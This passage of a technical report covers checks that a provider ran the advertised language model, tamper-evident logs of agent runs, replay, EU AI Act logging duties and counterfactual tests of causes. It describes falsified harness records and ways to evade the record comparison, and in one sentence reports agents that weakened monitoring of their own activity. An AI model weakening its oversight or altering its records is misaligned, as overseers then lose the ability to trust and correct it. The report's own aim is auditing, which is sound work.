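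$$s_i = z_i + T g_i, \qquad \delta = s_{\hat{t}} - s_{t^*}$$

Here $\hat{t}$ is the token with the highest total in the verifier's calculation, and $t^*$ is the token the provider claims to have sampled. The score $\delta$ is zero if they are the same, and otherwise measures how far the total for $t^*$ is below the total for $\hat{t}$.

In the kettle example, the verifier's logits are 2 for "refuse" and 1 for "approve". Suppose the seed gives noise of 0.32 and 1.30, and the temperature is 1. The totals are 2.32 and 2.30, so the verifier would have sampled "refuse". If the provider claims "approve", the score is 0.02. Rounding could easily explain this. A provider whose logits came out as 1.99 and 1.02 would get totals of 2.31 and 2.32 and correctly pick "approve". If the provider claims "refer", with a logit of 0 and noise of 0.10, the score is 2.22, far more than rounding normally produces.

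The verifier feeds the provider's finished letter through the model in a single pass and gets logits for every position, each based on the words that precede it in the letter. One changed word therefore doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison, as it would if the verifier generated its own letter. A server can also often process finished text three to five times as fast as it generates new text. The verifier then averages the scores over many tokens, capping very large ones so that a few outliers don't dominate, and compares the average with a threshold set from runs known to be faithful.

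### How many tokens a check needs

Karvonen and colleagues report that provider and verifier chose the same token more than 98% of the time, except with Qwen3-30B, where the rate fell to 97% on an older type of GPU and 95% with different serving software. A high match rate is limited evidence on its own, because many tokens are nearly certain whatever the noise. When the provider used the wrong seed, 76% to 85% of tokens still matched, and when it compressed the weights to four bits, 92% or 93% did. Much of the information is in the size of the gaps.

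They measure detection by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen faulty batch scores higher than a randomly chosen faithful one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means the scores separate the two groups completely. The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B, the hardest of the three models they tested. In the "8-bit cache" column, the server compresses the intermediate results it stores for earlier tokens.

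| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| 300 | 0.9993 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

A single refusal letter may not be enough to expose 4-bit compression, even though it is about 300 tokens long. Karvonen and colleagues drew their 300 tokens at random from many texts. Tokens in a single letter resemble one another more, and a letter full of standard phrases could contain few places where the model's top choices for the next token were nearly tied.

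AUC also covers every possible threshold, including some with far too many false alarms. When Karvonen and colleagues allowed at most 1% of faithful batches to be flagged, the AUC for the 8-bit cache at 300 tokens fell from 0.92 to 0.59, on a scale where 0.5 is still chance. If one batch in a hundred came from a compressed model, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would be wrong in about half of its alarms, even if it caught every compressed batch.

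The seed makes the method hard to fool. Without it, a verifier can still calculate cross-entropy, which measures how probable the provider's tokens are on average under the verifier's own model. But a provider can defeat this check by lowering the temperature of a compressed model until the average matches what the verifier expects. In Karvonen and colleagues' test, this reduced cross-entropy detection almost to chance, while Token-DiFR still detected the compression.

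### Deciding how much variation to accept

The verifier has to allow for rounding differences between faithful providers, but for some models these differences are as large as the faults it is meant to detect.

For a faithful set-up running Qwen3-30B, the 99.9th percentile score was at most 0.01 on an H200 chip like the verifier's and 4.02 on an older A100. Compressing the cache to 8 bits on the H200 raised it to only 1.80. A verifier that accepts both chips therefore has to set a looser threshold, which is why the table shows such poor results for the temperature change. When provider and verifier used the same type of chip and the same software, Karvonen and colleagues detected even the smallest faults within a few thousand tokens.

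They also ran the uncompressed model with Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM. The average score was 0.06, slightly above the 0.05 for 4-bit compression, so they left the Hugging Face configuration out of the accepted set. A statistical test can't determine whether to accept it. A shop has to decide whether it is paying for a set of weights or for behaviour close to a particular implementation of them.

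The choice of score also affects which faults a verifier can detect. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a fault somewhat similar to Anthropic's third one. For 1% of tokens, the software ignored the probabilities and picked at random from the two most likely options. For Qwen3-30B, the average score did not separate this fault from variation between chips, but a score that counted only the largest gaps separated them completely at 10,000 tokens. A verifier would benefit from using several scores, since a fault that slightly affects every token looks different from one that badly affects a few.

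In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tried the method on five companies selling access to Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's scores were close to those of the uncompressed model, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra scored higher. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference. The researchers could infer from a high score that a provider was running something other than their reference, but they still had to find out what it was and whether it was worse.

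### Who chooses the seed

That test used temperature zero, which needs no shared seed. It can catch honest mistakes, but a dishonest provider could run the proper model for temperature-zero requests and a cheaper one for all others. Checking ordinary traffic requires the provider to accept seeds and disclose its sampling code. The checker also needs the model's weights, so only the developer, or someone it trusts with the weights, can check a closed model such as GPT-6 or Claude.

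A party with an interest in the answer can also cheat if it picks the seed. A shop that prefers refusals could try several seeds and keep the first refusal letter. With a refusal probability of 0.67, three attempts would produce at least one refusal 96% of the time, and the chosen letter would pass Token-DiFR perfectly. The customer needs to know that somebody else chose the seed, or that the shop committed to it before seeing any result.

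### Other kinds of check

Several other methods are available, and they differ in what a successful check supports.

| Method | What a pass supports | What the check needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact re-execution | The declared model, settings and seed give exactly this text | Weights, seed, identical software and GPU type | A full rerun |
| Token-DiFR | The text is close to what the model would sample with this seed | Weights, seed and sampling code | One pass over the text |
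| Activation fingerprint | The model gives these internal values when it processes this text | Weights and data from the provider | One pass, plus extra data for each token |
| Distribution test | The provider's answers resemble the reference's answers overall | A trusted source of answers | Many samples |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A model with these committed weights carried out the computation | A provider that generates proofs | Very heavy computation |
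| Secure hardware | A genuine chip loaded the approved software | Special chips and trust in their maker | Depends on the chip and set-up |

*Exact re-execution.* In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial system built by their own company, Eigen Labs. The operator signs a receipt for each reply and posts an encrypted record to storage that it cannot later alter. Anyone who doubts the reply can have a committee run the request again and vote on whether every byte matches. If the operator loses the vote, it forfeits part of a deposit. If cheating gains the operator $100 when undetected and costs it $9,900 when detected, cheating loses money on average once more than 1% of replies are challenged.

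Alves and colleagues recorded identical results in all 10,000 runs on H100 chips, with latency about 1.8% higher than for ordinary software. No results matched between A100 and H100 chips. The paper gives no figures for the cost of a challenge. The committee's verdict is reliable only if honest members own at least two thirds of the deposited money. Faulty memory in one set-up also caused mismatches during testing until the team turned on error correction, so a strict equality test can make a hardware fault look like fraud.

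*Activation fingerprints.* Activations are the numbers a model computes internally on the way to its logits. TOPLOC, as Karvonen and colleagues describe it, has the provider send the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the final layer, packed into a polynomial to save space. Their own alternative, Activation-DiFR, multiplies the list of activations $a$ by a random matrix $P$ that both sides know, which shrinks thousands of numbers to a handful while roughly preserving distances. The verifier computes its own activations $\hat{a}$ and measures

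$$d = \lVert Pa - P\hat{a} \rVert_2$$

Small differences show up in the activations even when the chosen token is the same, so this check needs far less text. It detected 4-bit compression with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens. To detect the 8-bit cache equally well on Qwen3-30B, Activation-DiFR needed about 0.3 bytes per token when both sides used H200 chips and 7.25 when the provider used A100s. TOPLOC needed about 0.6 and 32 bytes per token in the same two setups.

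However, a matching fingerprint shows that the text is consistent with the model, but it doesn't show that the model sampled the text. An employee of the shop could write the refusal by hand, run it through the advertised model and send the activations from that run. The verifier would process the same letter, get nearly the same activations and find nothing wrong. Karvonen and colleagues' results confirm this limitation, since Activation-DiFR detected a wrong seed no better than chance when false alarms were kept below 1%.

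They argue that fingerprints still remove the main financial reason to cheat, because a provider must run the full model to produce them. Their own figure for the speed of processing finished text suggests that this is somewhat too strong. A provider could write the letter with a cheap model and then pass it once through the expensive one, for a fraction of what it would cost to write it there. Using a fingerprint together with Token-DiFR would expose this, because the cheap model's words would often differ from those the shared seed requires.

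Tests of output distributions need neither activations nor a shared seed. Model Equality Testing, proposed by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, checks whether answers from the provider and answers from a trusted source could come from the same distribution. It compares how similar answers are within each group with how similar they are across groups.

For the kettle, suppose the trusted model's probabilities for "refuse", "approve" and "refer" are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the provider's are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Two verdicts from the trusted model agree 51.5% of the time, and two from the provider agree 46% of the time. If the distributions were the same, one verdict from each model would agree as often as two from the same model. Here they agree 48.3% of the time, just below 48.7%, the average of the other two rates. Detecting such a small gap takes many samples. The real test compares whole texts,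 character by character or token by token, which provides more information from each sample.

For each prompt, the rank-based uniformity test from Zhu and colleagues takes one reply from the provider and typically 100 from a local copy of the model. It ranks the provider's reply among the others by the probability that the local copy assigns to each. If the provider runs the same model, its replies to many prompts should fall evenly across the ranks. Karvonen and colleagues note that this test could not reliably detect 8-bit compression.

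How well such methods work depends heavily on the model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) applied a simple classifier, based on short runs of characters, to the texts released with Model Equality Testing. The classifier's AUC for detecting 4-bit compression was 1.00 for Llama-3 70B but 0.53, close to chance, for the 8B version.

For a closed model, the developer's own service can act as the trusted reference, and *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses it to check resellers. The client asks everyday questions with one-token answers and compares how often each answer comes up on the two services, using at most a few hundred output tokens per audit. The client draws new wordings each time, because a provider that recognised published test questions could send only those to the real model. The method is not designed to fully withstand a provider that imitates the real model's answer frequencies.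 It also cannot check the developer, because the developer's service is the reference.

Some hosted services restrict even this kind of evidence. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that many auditing methods need internal access that customers don't have, and tries to detect substitution from reasoning summaries alone.

### Proofs and secure chips

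A zero-knowledge proof would let a provider show, without revealing its weights, that it carried out a stated computation, but these proofs are slow to produce. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2024 system, zkLLM, that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At one pass per token, a refusal letter of 300 tokens would take nearly three days. A 2025 system took 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. Newer systems may be faster. In 2026, Alves and colleagues still put the time for a full pass at minutes to hours, although they have an interest in making the rival approach look slow.

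Spot checks can reduce the computation needed for verification. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditor poses as an ordinary user, sends random queries and uses verifiable computation to check the replies without seeing the weights. The design assumes a provider that cheats on at least 10% of queries. At that rate, 29 checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one dishonest reply, provided that every check of a dishonest reply succeeds. For a fault as rare as Anthropic's first, which initially affected 0.8% of requests, 29 checks would have only a 21% chance, and reaching 95% would take about 370. Random checks are therefore good at finding a provider that cheats routinely, but they give much weaker evidence about any particular refusal.

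Secure hardware offers another way to check which model ran. Some chips contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. The chip signs a statement identifying the software loaded there, and the customer checks the signature. If the statement also covers the weights and settings, the customer has good evidence of what ran, provided that the chip's maker is trustworthy and nobody has broken into the sealed area. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) combines this with recorded activations. The provider stores the values entering and leaving each block of the model's layers, and the customer recomputes selected blocks inside the sealed area. The customer can therefore check a closed model without recomputing all of it.

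A signed statement that approved software is running doesn't show whether that software has a bug. Anthropic's third fault came from a compiler that everyone involved meant to use, so a secure chip would have signed the statement anyway. An exact rerun with the same compiler could also have repeated the error. A reference on different hardware, with its own sampling code, would have been more likely to expose it, but comparing outputs across different hardware requires a wider tolerance.

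### The right model with the wrong instructions

All these methods test which model ran, on what input and with what settings, but not whether the answer is good. The quality of the answer can fall even when the process stays exactly as specified.

A check of the model server would not have caught the problems that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, reported in spring 2026, because the right model had faithfully processed the input it received. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to changes in the product around the model, and says that the company's API and the layer that runs the models were unaffected. On March 4, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning. From March 26, a bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour, which made the model forgetful and repetitive.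 On April 16, the company added an instruction to keep replies short, and later found that it lowered scores on one evaluation by 3%.

A check can miss a bad prompt if the verifier replays the prompt that was sent instead of rebuilding it from the user's messages. Rebuilding the Kimi K2 prompt would have revealed the marker that vLLM left out, while replaying vLLM's prompt would have produced a match. Similarly, if a refund system inserted last year's returns policy into the prompt, the model could wrongly refuse a refund and the output would still pass every test in the table.

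## Records of what a system did

Anyone who reads a saved copy of the prompt can spot an outdated returns policy in it. A good record lets a stranger reconstruct the kettle decision months later without relying on the shop staff's memory.

### What the record has to contain

| What the shop saves | In the kettle case | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| The full prompt, as the model received it | The shop's instructions, the customer's message, the photo, the receipt and the date added by the software | Whether the photo reached the model |
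| Retrieved documents | The returns policy, with its version number | Which policy the model applied |
| Model and software versions | The fixed model name, the provider's fingerprint code and the version of the shop's own program | Which system to rerun |
| Settings and seed | Temperature, reasoning level and, if the service accepts one, the seed | How the software drew the answer |
| Tool calls and their responses | The order lookup and the delivery date it returned | Whether the model had the right facts |
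| The output | The whole letter and the verdict that the shop's software extracted from it | Whether the software misread the letter |
| Human approvals | Who approved the letter, when, and the exact text | Whether a person took part in this decision |

Software can save most of this as it runs. *AgentRewind* (2026), a system that lets an agent go back and retry a step, writes one line of data for each call to a model or a tool. A model entry holds the messages, the settings, the descriptions of the available tools, the reply and the token count. A tool entry holds the tool's name, the arguments, the returned value and any error.

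The stage at which the software copies the prompt affects which errors the record can show. In the Kimi K2 case, vLLM dropped a setting after the developer had sent it, so a log of the developer's request would have looked correct. Only a copy of the final prompt would have shown that the marker was missing.

The record of an approval has to identify exactly what the person approved. If it contains only a name and a time, a reader can't tell whether the employee saw the final letter or an earlier draft. The record will often lack the model's raw reasoning, and any reasoning it does include may not be what caused the decision.

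### Replaying an agent's run

Tool responses deserve particular care when the refund system is an agent, a model that acts through tools and reads the results before continuing. Suppose the agent handles the kettle claim on 4 March as follows:

1. The model reads the claim and asks the order database for the customer's order.
2. The database returns a kettle, delivered on 27 January.
3. The model asks for the returns policy and gets a version that allows refunds for 30 days.
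4. The model writes a refusal and calls the tool that emails it.

In June, an investigator wants to replay the agent's work on the claim. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes software that can do this using stored responses. It restarts the agent's program with the original claim. Whenever the program is about to call the model, the software computes a hash (a short code derived from the content) of the whole request and looks for the same hash in the record. If it finds a match, it returns the stored reply instead of calling the model. It matches tool calls by the tool's name and a hash of the arguments. The agent repeats the same steps without sending the customer a second letter.

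The replay never calls the model, so it works even if the provider has retired the model or its servers round numbers differently under load. For the same reason, it gives no evidence about what the model would do if asked again. *The Log is the Agent* calls a successful replay in its strict mode "a proof that the run is reproducible", which is true only in the sense that the program reaches the same state when given the model's original answers.

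To test the model itself, the investigator has to call it again. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), which sets out a testing protocol for agents in finance, distinguishes two ways to do this. In a live rerun, the agent also calls its tools again, so a different result may come from the agent or changed data. In a controlled replay, the investigator freezes the data or fixes each tool's responses.

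A controlled replay is impossible if the shop didn't store the responses the agent originally received. By June the shop may have moved old orders to an archive, so the database returns no order and the agent refuses the refund for a new reason. Or the shop may now allow refunds for 60 days, so the agent approves the claim. In either case, the investigator couldn't tell whether the model had misread the delivery date in March or had correctly applied the policy it was given. Storing only the agent's queries would not help much.

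A controlled replay can diverge from the original run even when every response was recorded. The model might sample a different word and look up the order by email address instead of order number, and the record has no response to that request. *Replayable Financial Agents* therefore requires a rule, chosen in advance, for unmatched calls. The software could stop, return an error or query a live database, and each choice tests something slightly different. The permissive mode in *The Log is the Agent* makes fresh calls where requests don't match and saves them as part of a new run, which at least keeps them separate from the original record.

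### Making changes to old entries visible

The shop writes and stores the record, and the shop has an interest in what it shows. After the customer complains, an employee could replace the old policy in the log with the current one. A hash chain makes such an edit detectable. Each entry gets a hash computed from its own content and the hash before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the content of entry $i$, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous hash, the two bars mean joining them end to end, and $H$ is the hash function. A common choice is SHA-256, which turns an input of any practical length into 256 bits.

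A toy example shows the effect. Each entry is a number, and its hash is the last two digits of the sum of that number and seven times the previous hash, starting from a hash of zero. The second entry then changes from 45 to 46.

| Entry | Original number | Original hash | Number after the edit | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim received | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Policy retrieved | 45 | 29 | 46 | 30 |
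| Refusal written | 30 | 33 | 30 | 40 |
| Letter sent | 8 | 39 | 8 | 88 |

If the employee changes only the policy entry, a checker computes 30 where the log has 29. Correcting that hash causes a mismatch at the next entry, so the employee would have to recompute every later hash, and the last one would change from 39 to 88. In the toy version, the employee could cheat by using 145 instead of 45, since both give 29. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same hash.

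However, a computer can recompute the whole chain quickly, so the chain protects against tampering by the shop only if someone else holds one of its hashes. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system that decides what agents may do and logs each decision, acknowledges that someone with full control of the database could rewrite the whole log undetected unless the operator had saved a recent hash elsewhere. The operator could save it in storage that prevents overwriting or in a public log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly notes that people must still trust the operator if the operator runs its own append-only log. The refund shop could use a cheaper method and print the latest hash on every letter. A customer who kept the letter could then expose any later change to the entries that the hash covers.

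Checking one entry in a plain chain means processing everything from that entry up to the saved hash. A Merkle tree makes this much faster. The software hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. With four entries,

$$\text{root} = H\big(H(h_a \| h_b) \,\|\, H(h_c \| h_d)\big)$$

To prove that entry $c$ is in the log, the shop supplies $h_d$ and the combined hash of $a$ and $b$. The customer hashes entry $c$, combines the result with these two values in turn and compares the final hash with the root. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof. Since $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576, a proof for a log of a million entries needs at most twenty hashes, which take up 640 bytes with SHA-256. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a proof for a log of 80 million events took up only 3 kilobytes.

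Certificate Transparency, the public system that records the certificates websites use to identify themselves, uses logs of this kind. It also uses consistency proofs, which show that a newer version of the log extends an older one. Without them, a dishonest operator could give the customer one root and the ombudsman another.

A Merkle proof also lets the shop disclose the kettle entry without handing over other customers' claims. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) combines such proofs with encryption, so an operator can reveal one event and keep the rest secret.

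### Missing and false entries

A hash chain protects only the entries written to it. If the refund system never logged a refusal, there is no entry to check, and if it logged an approval that no employee gave, the chain preserves the false entry. For this reason, *Agent Flight Recorder* lists completeness as a non-goal.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with coding agents in *Hearsay*. The harness, the program that runs an agent's tools, normally also writes the record. They added a hash chain to one harness and then made it falsify its record while it ran. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs, including 14 in which the harness left out the model's reply and 14 in which it added a sentence the model had never produced.

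Records can also be incomplete by accident. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used harness, exactly as released. When the model made several tool calls in one reply, or a call with an argument the harness didn't accept, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This affected 19 of 28 runs in one set. Across all the harnesses they tested, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, who could not have identified them from the records alone.

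Careful reading does not reliably show whether a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the clean ones. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones.

A second record, written by a separate program that the harness could not control, worked much better. It logged the messages between harness and model, the processes the harness started and the files it changed. Comparing the two records in both directions exposes omissions and inventions. Dai and colleagues fixed their rules in advance and tested them on 84 runs with a model from a third company. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. It reported no invented text in the 84 clean records, and the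 omissions it reported in 15 of them were real calls that SWE-agent had dropped.

In an earlier test, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations, but with only the exceptions that Dai and colleagues had named beforehand, it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records. They reduced the false alarms to one by adding exceptions after seeing the records. An attacker who knew the rules could also get past the first version of the comparison by repeating a genuine sentence where it didn't belong. All 35 such attempts succeeded against that version, and a one-line change then stopped them.

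The second record must cover actions as well as messages. In one experiment, a program changed failed test results to passes before they reached the model or the harness's message log, so the log also showed passes. The process log still contained the failed tests' exit codes, which revealed the change in all 11 cases.

None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three kept only an append-only log that they wrote themselves, and the other 13 lacked even that.

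Yue Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a second source is necessary. Suppose the shop claims that an employee approved every refusal in March, and its log contains 100 refusals, all approved. If the system also sent a 101st refusal without approval or a log entry, the claim would be false but the log would be the same. No method that reads only this log can confirm the claim, however many signatures and hashes the log has.

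Disproving the claim takes much less evidence. One refusal letter from the system is enough if the email server recorded it and a complete approval log has no matching approval. If part of the approval log is missing, the right verdict is "undecidable", because the shop may have lost the record of the employee's approval.

Yue Zhao and colleagues illustrate their method with an invented law office where an agent emails documents. In one example, the agent's log records that a user clicked to confirm in its chat window, but the separate server that issues permissions has no permission for that email. They count this as a breach of the firm's policy, which requires a permission naming the recipient and the exact attachment. A person could give one permission for a whole batch, which might work better than clicking "yes" a hundred times. An email server adds little if the agent can send letters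 by another route. They haven't tested the method on real records, and their proof gives only necessary conditions.

For refunds, the email server is a better second source than the payment company, because a refused refund leaves no payment to check. A separate team or company should run the server. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring of their own activity, which is a reason to keep records where the system they describe cannot alter them.

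### Recording changes and approvals

The kettle refusal may result from a decision someone made weeks earlier, such as loading the wrong policy file. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a record that covers a system's whole life, from the choice of model and training data to updates and incidents.

Their architecture has three layers. The first, Capture, collects events from the software that trains, tests, deploys and runs the model. It also collects three kinds of human decision: approvals, waivers of normal requirements, and formal statements, such as a statement that the organisation has a licence for its data. For each decision, it records the person responsible, the reason and the systems covered. The second layer, Store, puts the events into a hash-chained log that accepts only additions. The third, Use,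 lets an auditor verify the chain, assemble a timeline for one model or deployment, and export part of the record as evidence.

Every event has the same few fields, including a time, an actor, an event type, identifiers for the model, data and deployment, and the two hashes. An industry could add its own rules, such as requiring an approval before every deployment. In the kettle case, the trail might show that an engineer changed the policy file on 2 March and that nobody approved the change.

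Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small open-source Python library to show that the design is workable. It attaches to common training and web software, and a command-line tool lets managers record approvals. For ordinary requests, the library stores hashes of the request and reply, the response time and, optionally, a short preview. An investigator could use the hash to confirm that the customer's copy of the letter is genuine, but to recover a lost letter, the shop would also need the detailed record of the run.

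The paper describes the library's overhead as modest but reports no measurements of its speed or storage needs. It also reports no attempts to defeat the library and no trial with auditors. It illustrates the benefits with two invented cases, a bank's mortgage chatbot and an assistant that drafts doctors' notes, and calls for studies of how auditors and developers would use such trails. The design looks feasible, but there is no evidence yet that it makes investigations faster or more accurate.

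They also claim too much when they write that replaying the chain shows that nobody has altered or truncated the trail. If someone deletes the last ten entries, the remaining chain still passes the check unless the auditor knows the latest hash from another source. Their architecture supports outside timestamps and signatures but doesn't require them. They are more cautious about causes, and grant that a trail shows the order of events but not that one led to another.

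### Logging duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many systems used in hiring and credit scoring. A system that handles kettle refunds almost certainly falls outside that category, but a rejected loan raises the same questions.

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, such systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and that help the provider and the organisation using the system to monitor it. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.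 The article doesn't specify that a credit-scoring system's log must contain the prompt, the model version or the tool responses.

Separate articles require providers and deployers to keep the logs. Article 19, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* (2024), applies to the provider, which develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market. Article 26, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. These duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, so a lender that rents its model has no duty under Article 26 to keep records that only its supplier holds.

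These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring. They start on 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I, such as the medical device laws. The regulation gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay.

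A high-risk system already in use on the starting date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A lender could put a scoring system into service in November 2027 and never have to meet the logging rules, as long as it made no such change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

The standards that should fill in the details are close to completion but not final. According to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 sets out the technical side of AI logging. The European standard prEN 18229-1 builds on it and maps it to the AI Act, so that a company that follows the European standard can be presumed to comply with the Act. The draft in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC sent out for comment in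 May, has sections on choosing events to log, storage, protection and privacy. In September, Yue Zhao and colleagues found ISO/IEC 24970 at the final-draft stage and prEN 18229-1 "under approval". CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry for the European adoption of the international standard, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), gives June 2027 as the publication date, which would leave companies about six months before the first deadline.

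### Who holds the evidence

The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on Annex III systems. Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) says the deployer must explain the role the AI system played and the main elements of the decision. A rejected borrower would therefore ask the lender, not the company that made the model.

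In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, published in November 2026 by the IAPP, an association for privacy and AI governance professionals, Jankov and Piernot argue that an organisation that must explain a decision, such as a lender, often lacks the evidence to do so. The decision comes from a chain of models, data sources, business rules and human steps that several companies may control. Business software often logs an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, retrieved documents, thresholds or later processing that shaped the result. Another IAPP article adds that most medium-sized companies have record-keeping policies, but often cannot prove that these cover the AI systems in question or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

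The refund shop can easily close part of this gap by saving the prompt, the policy and the tool responses, which all pass through its own software. It cannot save the provider's server settings or the raw reasoning, and would need a contract that gives it access to them. Provider records can be useful when they exist. Dai and colleagues retrieved a model provider's own copies of 708 calls, and every one matched their second record byte for byte.

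### Privacy, storage and trade secrets

A complete record of the kettle claim contains the customer's name, address, photo and order history. This record helps the customer in a dispute but harms them if it leaks. *Chronicle* (2026), a tool for testing agents against recorded runs, removes secrets and personal data before saving a run. That suits software tests but can hinder an investigation. If the tool replaces the delivery address with a placeholder, nobody can check later whether the model misread the address, and a rerun would use a different prompt from the original.

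*aiAuthZ* keeps the full content in encrypted form until a retention period ends, then erases it. The hashes stay, so the chain still verifies and the record still shows that a decision took place and how it ended. This seems a better fit for refunds, provided the period is longer than the time customers have to complain. If the erased text was short, such as a name, someone could still recover it by hashing a list of guesses and comparing the results with the remaining hash. Hashing the text together with a secret random number, and later erasing both, prevents this.

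A shop can store its records on an ordinary hard disk. If each claim takes three megabytes, mostly for the photo, a thousand claims a day add up to about 1.1 terabytes a year, and the disk can hold several years of that. Records of long-running agents can grow much faster, because each call to the model usually repeats the whole conversation so far. An agent that makes 50 calls and adds 2,000 tokens each time produces 100,000 tokens of new text, but saving every request in full takes about 2.5 million. Storing only the new text avoids most of this. Dai and colleagues' second record took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, though they estimate that 1.08 times would have been enough without repeated copies of the same files. Ojewale and colleagues expect that searching millions of entries for the few that matter will be a larger problem than storing them.

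Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because each company may have a good reason to withhold its part of the record. The shop might not want to reveal its rules for spotting fraud, and the model's supplier won't publish its training data. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that each company publish a signed reference to its private record, containing a hash of that record and a few harmless details such as the model version. If a court later orders the supplier to produce the full record, the customer's expert can confirm that it matches the hash. Publishing the reference does not oblige the supplier to keep the record, so the shop's contract would have to specify how long the supplier must keep it.

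## Tracing an output to its causes

A complete record of the kettle claim shows that the model received a photo, a delivery date and a 30-day returns policy, and then wrote a refusal. It does not show what led to the refusal. The log could look the same whether the model compared the dates or reacted to something irrelevant, such as the tone of the customer's message.

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild, 2026) distinguishes lineage, which returns the records that contributed to a result, from attribution, which estimates what influenced it. All three authors have ties to a company building a rival kind of model, but the distinction is still useful. The shop can look up which policy file went into the prompt, but it can only estimate how much the policy mattered. Evidence of influence can come from the sources the model cites, the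 reasoning it writes, its training data or its internal computation. The usual way to test such evidence is to change something and see whether the output changes.

### Changing one fact

Suppose an investigator thinks the model refused because the kettle arrived 36 days before the claim. The obvious test is to change the delivery date from 27 January to 10 February, 22 days before the claim, and run the request again. The date has to change everywhere, including on the receipt, or the new prompt will contain a contradiction that the original did not.

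Keeping the same seed gives both runs the same random draws, but it can still hide the effect of the date. Suppose, in the simplest case, that the verdict is a single token and the new date lowers the probability of refusal from 0.67 to 0.20. The original letter was a refusal, so the draw was below 0.67. If it was 0.50, the model now approves the refund, and the investigator rightly concludes that the date mattered. If it was 0.10, the model refuses again, and the date looks irrelevant even though it changed the probability. This would happen with about 30% of the draws that could have produced the original refusal.

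The opposite mistake can happen when the model reasons before it decides. Changing the customer's name might alter one early word of the reasoning, after which the same random numbers select from different options. This makes the second run close to a fresh draw. Even if the name has no effect on the chance of refusal, the second run won't end in a refusal about a third of the time, and the investigator will wrongly attribute the difference to the name.

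Running each version many times with different seeds avoids both mistakes. Suppose 200 runs of each version give these results:

| Version of the request | Refusals in 200 runs | Change from the original | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 134 | | |
| Delivery date changed to 10 February | 40 | −47 points | ±9 points |
| Customer's name changed | 131 | −1.5 points | ±9 points |

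This is stronger evidence of causation because the lucky and unlucky draws roughly balance out in each group, as they do in a randomised trial. Only the date differs systematically between the first two rows, so it must account for nearly all of the gap. The test also measures the size of the effect, which a single pair of runs can't do. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) uses the same kind of quantity to score a document $d$ that a model cites for a claim $c$:

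$$\text{score}(d, c) = P(c \mid d \text{ present}) - P(c \mid d \text{ removed})$$

The fixed-seed test is still useful because it is the only one that applies to this particular letter and draw. But it needs a server that repeats its outputs exactly, and many hosted models don't accept a seed. Anyone who can send the request 400 times can compare refusal rates instead.

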